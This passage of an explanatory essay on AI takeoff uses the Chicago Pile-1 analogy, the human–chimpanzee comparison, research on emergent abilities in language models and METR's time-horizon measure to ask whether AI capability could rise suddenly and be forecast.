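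A straight line through the values for layers 51 and 54 reaches zero at layer 55.8. Even the early data would have given a usable forecast. A line through layers 15 and 25 reaches zero at about layer 47, and one through layers 36 and 45 at layer 53. The estimates improved as the pile grew, and the early ones put the critical point too early, which is the safer direction for an error. Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success* reports that, days before the pile was finished, Fermi could predict the critical point "almost to the exact brick."

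Fermi could not have done this from theory and small-scale tests alone. The team had tested samples of each arrangement of uranium and graphite beforehand, but he concluded that these tests had underestimated the multiplication factors by about 0.003 or 0.004. One layer past the critical point brought k only 0.0006 above 1, so an error of that size was equivalent to several layers. The team needed theory to know to plot R²/A, and daily measurements to see where the curve was heading.

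### What the pile implies for AI

Yudkowsky has used this example since at least 2008, when his essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* contrasted a k of 0.9994 with one of 1.0006. He called the analogy with self-improving AI inexact, because a pile repeats the same reaction while an AI would need to find a new improvement each time. In his later debate with Christiano (2021), he used the pile as a counterexample to Christiano's general thesis that a slightly worse version of a technology comes first and is nearly as useful. Yudkowsky says an almost critical pile did come first, but only by an hour.

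He is right about usefulness, since a pile of 50 layers did not produce 90% of a reactor's power. But the smaller piles were informative. The foil reading rose almost 300-fold between layers 15 and 54, and anyone who plotted its inverse had plenty of warning that the pile was approaching criticality. A forecaster who wants to know whether AI will surprise people should therefore ask whether a comparable measurement exists for AI, as well as whether the curve is steep.

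A commenter on the 2008 essay similarly objected that Fermi had a precise model, from which he could predict that something important would happen between layers 56 and 57. In the commenter's view, the story shows that a good model is more reliable than assuming one more layer will be like the last, but it gives no reason to think that AI has such a layer. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* accepts the point about Fermi but draws a gloomier conclusion, arguing that the experiment was safe because Fermi understood the process, and that nobody understands AI nearly as well.

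### Humans and chimpanzees

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution as evidence about intelligence itself. They point out that human and chimpanzee brains contain the same main structures. Humans have a more developed prefrontal cortex and some different wiring, but no extra module for engineering. The largest visible difference is size, and our ancestors' brains grew to that size gradually over a few million years.

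If brain size stands in for compute, a threefold difference is about half an order of magnitude. That would be just enough to go from 10% to 90% success on the steep curve in the earlier worked example, and at its recent growth rate, training compute triples in about eight months. Yet AI models have tripled in size many times without a comparable effect each time. According to the supplement, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion, which is more than six triplings in about four years. The argument requires only one exceptionally steep place, but it provides no indication of where that place is.

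Brain size is also an imperfect stand-in. In *New report*, a 2013 post announcing a paper on the subject, Yudkowsky says he thinks the growth of hominid brains shows that larger brains had become more worthwhile for survival and reproduction, presumably because their wiring had improved. He therefore warns against treating that growth as a direct measure of how intelligence scales with size. If he is right, some of the gain in intelligence that the comparison attributes to size came from better design.

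### Was evolution aiming at the same thing?

Christiano's main reply is that evolution was not selecting for what humans excel at. The AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes and criticizes this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). On Christiano's account, chimpanzees depend little on technology, science or accumulated culture, so evolution could pass over simple changes that would have made them much better at these things for a long time. Natural selection does not favor a trait because it will help distant descendants. It also acts on individuals, who gain much less from passing on knowledge than their group does. Once selection began to favor these abilities, they improved quickly. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful throughout development.

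AI Impacts says it is unclear that humans are so far ahead of earlier hominids by the standard evolution applied, which was roughly the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially. It infers that a designer who aimed at humanlike success from the start should be able to make agents with chimp-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable. Separately, it answers the argument from brain size by arguing that if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it, and no easy improvement would be left for the last moment. The growth in training compute since 2010 is consistent with this argument.

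Yudkowsky thinks evolution's aims are irrelevant. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so if a few genes turned a chimp-like ancestor into something that could eventually build nuclear plants, then small changes to a design can have that effect. This is a good argument that such changes exist, but it is weaker as evidence about AI, because the size of the gain may have depended on how poorly the ancestor's brain suited such work. A small correction to a neglected design can help far more than the same correction to one that thousands of engineers have already tuned.

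### Culture

The other common reply is that individual humans may not be so much smarter than apes. Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* compares what humans and other species pass on when a generation dies. In most species, nearly everything the animals learned is lost, and only the slow change in their genes carries over. Humans teach their children, who start from what earlier generations found out. A modest difference in the ability to learn from others could therefore grow over thousands of years into a vast difference in achievement, without a steep rise in what a single brain can do.

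Ngo accepts that culture matters but thinks it may have a threshold too. He cites experiments by Lewis and Laland suggesting that the value of culture rises exponentially with the accuracy of copying. If each learner has a probability p of copying a skill correctly, the expected length of the chain of people who pass it on, counting the first person, is 1/(1 − p), the same calculation as for the pile. Raising p from 90% to 95% doubles the expected length from 10 people to 20, and at 99% it is 100. If a species' memory and social skills improved steadily, culture could therefore go from nearly worthless to very valuable within a short stretch of evolution.

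This leaves open why no other species developed culture like ours. Ngo considers three explanations and gives rough odds that each is the most important. He puts 40% on advanced culture being of little use to animals without near-human general and social skills, 45% on evolution failing to select for it, and 15% on it being too complex for animals to acquire. Only the second explanation supports Christiano's view. The other two imply that some abilities become much more valuable, or much easier to add, once the rest are in place, and the same could be true of AI.

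The second explanation also makes it odd that early culture never took hold among chimps, if it would have been so useful to them. Language needs both a speaker and a listener, so a single mutant able to talk would gain nothing, and speakers might lie. But Ngo notes that many altruistic behaviors overcame similar obstacles by starting among relatives. He still considers this explanation the most likely, because he can easily imagine a few thousand years of deliberate breeding producing chimps with useful cultural skills. One participant in the discussion of his post, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, argued that if evolution had merely taken an odd route, selection for early forms of culture should benefit many species, including chimps, even if their brains stayed the same size, though nobody has run that experiment.

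### Could AI developers miss something just as simple?

Christiano's reply also requires developers to be better than evolution at spotting simple, powerful changes, which Ngo doubts. Researchers neglected neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, and he suspects that someone who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted how much it could help a chimp. He gives a 50% chance that some simple changes would make animals much better at culture, and a 30% chance that humans will continually pursue every such change to AI. Christiano's argument needs both, so by Ngo's estimates it has at most a 30% chance of being right. Ngo calls his estimates very rough and says that writing the post moved him only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff.

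Ngo also considered what happens when developers find an overlooked idea late. If ideas and compute can substitute for each other, steady growth in compute smooths out the irregular arrival of ideas. If they are complements, each idea is worth more when there is more compute to apply it to. An overlooked idea that would have brought a modest gain in 2015 could then bring a very large one if developers found it in 2026, because they could immediately use it at a far greater scale. Ngo leaned toward the second view, arguing that researchers increasingly look for methods that exploit compute.

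He also mentions a reason to expect smoother progress in AI than in evolution. People can make up for what an AI system lacks, so a system with large gaps can still be useful at work. A wild animal has no such help and must be competent at everything it needs to survive.

### When people know that a threshold will pay

AI Impacts has a more general reply, which would apply even if AI capability rose steeply at some point. It considers "payoff thresholds," levels of performance at which a small technical improvement brings a large gain in value. For example, a slightly better boat may be the first that can reach the next island. AI Impacts argues that such gains attract effort in advance, until that effort offsets much of the benefit.

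Suppose guns fire at 100 meters a second, and a gun that fires just above 500 meters a second would be a hundred times as useful as one that fires just below. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to make the faster gun. If it costs 90 times as much as the old one, the buyer gets only about 11% more value per dollar. If its cost then falls by 20% a year, the rest of the hundredfold gain arrives over about twenty years. The speed of guns may well jump, however, because manufacturers have a reason to skip the speeds in between. AI Impacts therefore expects value to be smoother than technical performance, which is the reverse of what critics of premise 3 usually fear.

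AI Impacts offers this as a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. Its one example is the atomic bomb, which was a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously in destruction per dollar. Chicago Pile-1 fits the first half of the argument. According to Atomic Archive, the government was already negotiating with DuPont over the plant that became the $350 million Hanford works before the pile had been shown to work. It could take that risk because physicists knew what would happen above k = 1 and roughly how to get there.

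The argument fails if the gun makers don't know that 500 meters a second is special, because they then have no reason to pay extra to reach it. Suppose they make their guns 10% faster each year because faster guns are slightly better. They pass 500 in the seventeenth year at an ordinary price, and value per dollar rises about a hundredfold at once. Evolution was in this position with human intelligence, since it could not select for abilities that would be useful only later.

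AI developers are somewhere in between. They know that more capable systems will be worth more, and they now spend ahead of revenue, but the rush for chips in 2023 began only after ChatGPT showed what there was to gain. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, also from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that an outside observer could not have found the critical point by looking at primate brains, and that AI engineers cannot say where their own critical points are either. Heavy spending in all directions would bring developers to such a point sooner, but the cost would have no reason to rise along with the gain unless they were paying specifically to reach that point.

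## Skills that appear suddenly as language models grow

As developers add compute, language models' loss falls smoothly, but their scores on some tasks stay near zero or chance and then climb steeply. For example, when researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models, from 2020, to add three-digit numbers, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025).

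The last step looks like a leap partly because OpenAI had no model of an intermediate size. The largest model took about 13 times as much compute as the second largest, and at the recent growth rate, compute takes 19 months to increase that much. Measured in log-odds, as in the earlier worked example, the score rose by 6.4 per tenfold increase in model size over the first step and by 3.4 over the second, so the curve was, if anything, flattening. Both slopes lie between the example's gentle slope (2) and its steep one (10).

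### The claim of 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples from several companies' models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ operations did much better.

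"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives an example of how a flat performance curve can mislead experts. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored no better than chance at every size, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and about eight times GPT-3's compute.

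Some techniques also helped only above a certain scale. Asking a model to write out its intermediate steps began to help only when the model had been trained with around 10²³ operations, and training to follow instructions lowered the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

The amount of training compute at which a skill appears varies between families of models. GPT-3 began to do three-digit arithmetic at about 2 × 10²² operations, while Google's LaMDA needed five times as many. Wei and colleagues also expected better training data to make abilities appear with less compute, so a threshold measured on one family of models is only a rough guide to the next.

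### The reply that scoring creates the jump

A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a grader gives credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it earns credit with probability p¹⁰.

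| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens in ten, on average | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The middle column improves steadily with per-token accuracy, while the last column stays near zero over a wide range and then rises sharply. A small test will usually miss the early progress because it records 0.1% as zero.

Strict scoring, which counts an answer as correct only if every token is right, can hide progress until late, but a fast rise in the score still requires the loss on that particular task to fall fast. If ℓ is the loss on each token of the answer, the chance of getting each token right is e^(−ℓ), and the chance of getting all L tokens right is e^(−Lℓ). For that chance to rise from 10% to 90%, Lℓ has to fall from 2.30 to 0.105, so ℓ has to fall by a factor of 22 whatever the length of the answer. If ℓ follows a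 power law in compute, a longer answer moves the steep part of the curve to a higher level of compute but doesn't make it any steeper when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They rescored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts the tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct an answer, and the sharp jumps became gradual improvement. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance under the original, stricter score. The researchers also found that two strict scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. One rule required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model put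 its highest probability on the right option.

Researchers could also produce sudden jumps by changing how they measured performance. As small image-processing networks grew, the error in their reconstructed pictures fell steadily. When the researchers instead counted only the reconstructions whose error was below a cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the skill suddenly.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even while the scores were flat. They still called the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation," because it did not account for jumps on classification tasks. The Schaeffer paper answers that multiple-choice scoring also uses a cutoff. It claims only that some of the reported emergent abilities were artifacts, not that language models never have them.

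### Tipping points that survive gentler scoring

If strict scoring alone caused the jumps, they should disappear under a continuous score. To check this, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same data (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*). They tested the models on 12 sets of problems in English and Chinese and plotted the scores against loss instead of size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how long they had trained.

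On eight of the sets, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four, two of exam questions and two of math word problems, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb. For the exam questions, the probability that the model gave to the right option, a measure with no cutoff, began to rise at the same point.

Another continuous measure, the Brier score, did improve earlier. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to each option, so lower is better. A model that gives each of four options a 25% chance scores 0.75. Models above the tipping point approached 0.75 but did not beat it, which suggests that they were becoming less confident in wrong answers without yet learning anything about the right ones.

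Du and colleagues found that performance on four benchmarks stays flat until a model's loss falls below 2.2, then climbs gradually. This is compatible with premise 3, which rules out only steep changes. But it makes forecasting harder, because someone who had seen only the weaker models would have predicted no improvement on any of the four benchmarks.

It is less clear what the models learned when their scores began to rise sharply. They may have learned to handle the multiple-choice format, which later work connects with sudden gains on MMLU. But scores on a reading test in a similar format improved from the beginning. The math problems were not multiple-choice, but the team scored them only by whether the final answer was right.

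Berti and colleagues describe further evidence on both sides. Gu and colleagues mixed made-up biographies into ordinary web text and found that below a critical share of biographies, a model memorized almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. This transition appeared in the loss itself. Sun and Wang found no sharp jump on any of 12 benchmarks across two collections of public models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569. But the models differed widely in training data and methods, so pooling them could have hidden steep curves that rise at different thresholds in different models.

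### Training runs that differ only by luck

Most scaling studies train one model of each size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they taught 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with few models between those that had learned a method that worked on the longer numbers and those that had not.

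As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of the successful ones. The most common result jumped at the size where successful models began to outnumber unsuccessful ones. A researcher who trained one model per size could therefore have drawn a steep curve or a fairly straight one, depending on the random seeds.

Suppose a skill has a 20% chance of appearing in a model of one size and a 60% chance in a model of the next size up. A developer who trains one model of each size will see the skill only in the larger model 48% of the time and only in the smaller model 8% of the time.

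Zhao and colleagues also found one change that really was abrupt. No model could handle the longer numbers until it had three layers or, when they varied the width instead, two attention heads per layer. (Attention heads are the parts of a model that select which earlier tokens to use for the next prediction.) But this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the team approximated it with 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. They reset each copy's final layers to random values and retrained it on news text mixed with MMLU questions.

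- With 5% MMLU questions in the mix, most copies scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format.
- With 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25% that guessing earns.
- With more than 20%, all of them scored around 25% or higher.

A model three times as large did so consistently with only 10%. The two groups also remained visible when the team measured loss on the MMLU answers, while loss on the training text formed a single cluster. This is hard to reconcile with the view that scoring rules create all the jumps. The result does not show how often a frontier training run depends on luck, because the models were small and the skill that separated the two groups was mostly a matter of format.

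### What changes inside the model

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of the jumps. They studied Pythia, a family of public models with copies saved throughout training, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten models trained with different random seeds. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, and they learned it earlier on average.

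In an individual model, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved copies, typically less than 1% of the training run apart. At the same time, certain attention heads stopped attending about equally to all earlier tokens and began attending to specific ones. One type of head attended to the previous token and another to the token to be copied, and the model needed both.

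To test whether the heads caused the jump, the researchers copied attention patterns from the version of the model saved just after it into the version saved just before. Copying the 16 most influential patterns and changing nothing else recovered most of the gain, so the rest of the skill must already have been in place. In a separate artificial task, models that usually learned in sudden steps learned smoothly and almost at once when the researchers nudged their attention toward the right tokens.

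This is the situation Ngo worried about with overlooked ideas, where adding a missing piece makes everything built before it more valuable. It also shows why sudden gains are hard to see from outside. They did not show up in Pythia's training loss, and a skill can even get worse while the loss improves. *Copying Before Suppression*, a 2026 paper, reports such a case in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model tested on working out who receives something in a sentence that names two people. Between steps 1,000 and 5,000, the model's loss on ordinary text fell from 3.73 to 2.80, while its accuracy on the task fell below chance and then recovered.

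### A smooth curve made of small jumps

A language model can gain individual skills suddenly while its loss falls smoothly, if the loss is an average over a very large number of skills. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, or "quanta," which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently used ones first.

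A short derivation, which *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also sets out, shows how a power law results. Rank the skills by how often the model needs them, and let the frequency of the k-th be proportional to k^(−(1+α)), so that a few skills come up constantly and most are rare. Each time the model needs a skill it lacks, it pays a fixed penalty in loss. After it has learned the first n skills, the avoidable loss that remains is proportional to

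Σ k^(−(1+α)) over all k > n ≈ n^(−α)/α,

which is a power law in the number of skills learned. If α = 1, learning the thousandth skill removes only about 0.1% of the avoidable loss that is left. The model may have gone from helpless to fully competent at something, but nobody would notice it on the loss curve.

Several studies have since measured parts of the average loss separately. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) recorded the loss on a million individual tokens, each in its context. In the examples it shows from every stage of training, the loss on a token drops mostly within a limited stretch, and these stretches occur at widely different times. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, grouped pieces of text whose loss changed in similar ways and found frequent breakthroughs that were not visible in the overall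 average.

The details of the theory are less well supported. Michaud and colleagues describe their evidence from language models as tentative. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts well how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training.

If this picture is roughly right, the loss curve is a good guide to how much a model will learn next year, but not to which skills it will learn. To predict a particular skill, a forecaster would need to know how often it comes up in the training data and whether it depends on other skills. A model may still score zero on a task that requires five quanta after acquiring four of them.

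### How well people can predict scores

Gadre and colleagues accurately forecast an average over many tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined all 46 tasks from that study individually. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. The other 28 were not all sudden jumps, because some scores got worse with scale or rose and fell, and others were too noisy to show a clear trend or showed none at all.

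The trends also depended on how researchers ran the test. On a set of commonsense questions, scores moved up and down in Gadre's study but improved steadily in another group's, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Some of the irregularity probably comes from the tests rather than the models, and Lourie and colleagues think better methods might remove it. For now, developers need to check whether an individual skill follows a trend before they try to forecast it.

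Fermi's team solved a similar problem by plotting R²/A instead of the raw neutron count. The closest equivalent for language models may be a measure used by Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They give a model a worked solution to a hard problem and measure how well it predicts each token. A model may get better at predicting the solution before it can solve the problem itself, so this measure can improve while the score is still zero.

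The team combined 80 such measures and used them to rank 18 models on six difficult benchmarks in math, science and programming. They chose the combination using four of the benchmarks and tested it on the other two, repeating this for every split. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the models' actual results, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. This qualifies Du and colleagues' finding that loss predicts performance, which they based mainly on models trained on the same data.

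Patel and colleagues also tried to forecast the performance of new models, which is harder than ranking existing ones. They used early copies of a model to predict its accuracy after 18 times as much training compute, and their error was about half that of existing methods. At the recent rate of growth, an 18-fold increase takes about 21 months, so such a forecast would give useful warning.

The method can't predict a skill that no one has thought to test, because it needs a specific task and a good solution to it, either from a human expert or, as in these experiments, from stronger models. Looking inside the model might eventually help. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that models gradually built up the internal features they needed before suddenly mastering a task, but recognizing such features in advance requires knowing a good deal about the task.

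### When the all-or-nothing score is the right one

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best way to score an answer depends on what people want from it. In their arithmetic tests, partial credit measures a model's progress well but is a poor guide to how useful its answers are. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4,237 + 5,487 = 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 gets only one token wrong, but the error of 7,000 makes the answer worse than none for an accountant.

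The strict score is the relevant one when a single error ruins the result and the user can't easily find it. A payment to the wrong account number is one example, and a long calculation that feeds into another is a second. In a translation or a first draft of a report, by contrast, an editor can fix one wrong word in ten, so a model is worth something well before it gets everything right. Two customers of the same model can therefore have quite different experiences as it improves. One sees it get a little better every few months, and the other ignores it for years and then starts to rely on it. (The same multiplication of small errors matters even more for tasks with hundreds of steps, as METR's time horizon reflects.)

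In a middle case, only a perfect answer will do, but answers are easy to check. A programmer can run a test, for example, and a mathematician can use software that verifies proofs. If attempts are independent, the model in the table that gets half its tokens right needs about 1,000 tries on average to produce a perfect answer, the one with 90% accuracy needs about three, and the one with 99% needs barely more than one. Someone willing to make enough attempts can therefore get the answer from the weakest model, long before the benchmark score rises sharply. That includes an attacker looking for a way into a computer system, provided that nobody notices the failed attempts.

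## METR's time horizon and the compounding of small errors

A job with hundreds of steps can fail at any of them, so a small difference in reliability matters more the longer the job is. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is the best-known measure of how well AI handles long jobs. It curves sharply upward when plotted in hours, while the ECI rises in nearly a straight line over the same years.

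### How METR builds the measure

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put together 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, an early version of the METR paper that introduced the time horizon. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, such as picking out which of four files probably contains a password. Others include fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation (9 minutes), writing a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes) and making a financial program run 30 times faster (8 hours). The longest take around 30 hours.

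METR then paid skilled professionals to do the tasks and timed them. The paper draws on more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. AI agents, meaning models with software that lets them run commands and edit files, attempt each task several times, and a program scores the results.

For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve to the probability of success, P, on a task that takes a human t minutes:

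ln(P/(1 − P)) = c − b · log₂ t.

The constants c and b differ from agent to agent. At P = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the time horizon is h = 2^(c/b). Every doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by b. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which implies that b is around 0.6. With that slope, an agent succeeds on about 36% of tasks twice as long as its horizon and 12% of tasks ten times as long.

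The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an AI can still succeed or fail consistently on many of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

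### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of around 50 minutes, and the record had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) replaced its task suite in January 2026, the long-run doubling time stayed about the same, at 196 days. But growth had sped up around 2024, so that average was already out of date. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated a doubling time of roughly 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest figure, about 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

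A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. At the seven-month rate, a horizon of 50 minutes would have grown to six hours by November 2026. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. A horizon that started at 27 hours and doubled every 3.6 months would reach that length around September 2027.

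The estimates for single models are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 could do nearly every task in the suite, so few remained to show where it would start to fail, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on those tasks were unreliable. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. After the Opus 4.6 estimate, she called her software forecasts much too conservative, but in November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her guess, though measured on different tasks.

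The human times are uncertain too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks in the January suite and used an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis, carried this kind of uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. On an exponential trend, a constant factor only shifts the dates at which each horizon is reached, and at the current pace a factor of 2.3 shifts them by a little over four months.

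METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for. Stronger people work faster, so if this happened, METR would have underestimated the length of the long tasks relative to the short ones, and horizons would be doubling faster than it reports.

The tasks are a more serious limit. They have clear instructions, and a program can score the results. The people METR timed also had no prior knowledge of the code. On a few of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, so a task's measured length depends a lot on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, although performance improved at a similar pace on both kinds. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable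 Tasks* (2026), the November report also covers work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

### Why small gains in reliability go a long way

As with strictly scored answers, a model that gets each step right with probability p finishes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ if any mistake is fatal. Setting this equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the number of steps it completes half the time:

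H = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

Other success rates simply replace the 0.5.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When errors are rare, −ln(p) is almost the same as the error rate, 1 − p, so H is about 0.69/(1 − p). Halving the error rate doubles the task length H, whether errors fall from 2% to 1% or from 0.02% to 0.01%. The second improvement would hardly change the score on a test of single steps.

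*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to explain how AI progress could seem to slow down while the jobs AI can do keep getting longer. For H to double repeatedly from one step, accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and then 96%, with each gain smaller than the last. An investor who looked only at single-step accuracy might conclude that more compute was no longer worth buying.

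None of this requires capability to rise steeply with compute at any point. In the earlier worked example, where the curve was gentle, the log-odds of success rose by 1.4 a year. If the log-odds of getting a single step right rise at that rate, then once the error rate is small, it falls about fourfold a year and the horizon grows about fourfold a year. This steady exponential growth is not far from the 3.3-fold annual growth that METR originally found.

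Compounding makes the horizon grow quickly, but someone who wants AI to do a job of fixed length wouldn't see a sudden change either. As with long answers, going from a 10% to a 90% chance of success requires a 22-fold fall in the error rate, or about four and a half halvings, which takes 16 months at the current pace. METR's fitted curves are flatter than the formula predicts, and with a slope of 0.6 the same improvement would take a little over two years.

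The ability to recover from mistakes could have a more dramatic effect. If a model notices and repairs a share r of its errors, the horizon becomes about

H = 0.69/((1 − p)(1 − r)).

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a horizon of 69 steps if it repairs none of its errors, about 690 if it repairs 90% of them, and 6,900 if it repairs 99%. Each equal increase in r, the share of errors repaired, adds more to the horizon than the last, as with the neutron count in Fermi's pile, and at r = 1 the horizon has no limit. Kwa and colleagues list a better ability to adapt to mistakes among the main causes of longer horizons, so if a model got steadily better at catching its errors, its horizon could grow faster than an exponential trend. But a model repairs the obvious mistakes first, and it may be unable to recognize the rest, in which case r would level off well below 1.

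### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues studied how errors build up by giving a model a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The model had a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn it received a word, looked up the word's number and added that number to a running total. Since the instructions laid out every step, the model could fail only by carrying them out wrongly.

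They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half the runs to contain a mistake. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, although both could easily do a single addition, and the benefit of size showed no sign of ending within the range tested.

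The formula fails here because accuracy didn't stay constant. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong, and accuracy still declined as the runs went on. Two possible causes were the growing length of the text and the model's imitation of its own errors. To separate them, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers to include a chosen number of mistakes, then measured its accuracy on turn 100.

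Even when the record contained no errors, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than at the start, so some of the decline came from length. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to continue a text in the way it has been going. Models with over 200 billion parameters mostly overcame the effect of length but continued to imitate their mistakes.

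For the versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering, accuracy on turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. A final test measured the largest number of words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% of its totals correct. Without written reasoning, none of the models tested got past about six. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

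If the errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made one in about 9,750 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in about 1,940, which correspond to per-step accuracies of 99.990% and 99.948%. That gap of about 0.04 percentage points would account for a fivefold difference in the length of the jobs they can complete.

Addition is a special case, though, because a single wrong total ruined the run in the first experiment, whereas a coding agent can run the code, see it fail and fix the error. Sinha and colleagues say their measure gives no credit for such corrections.

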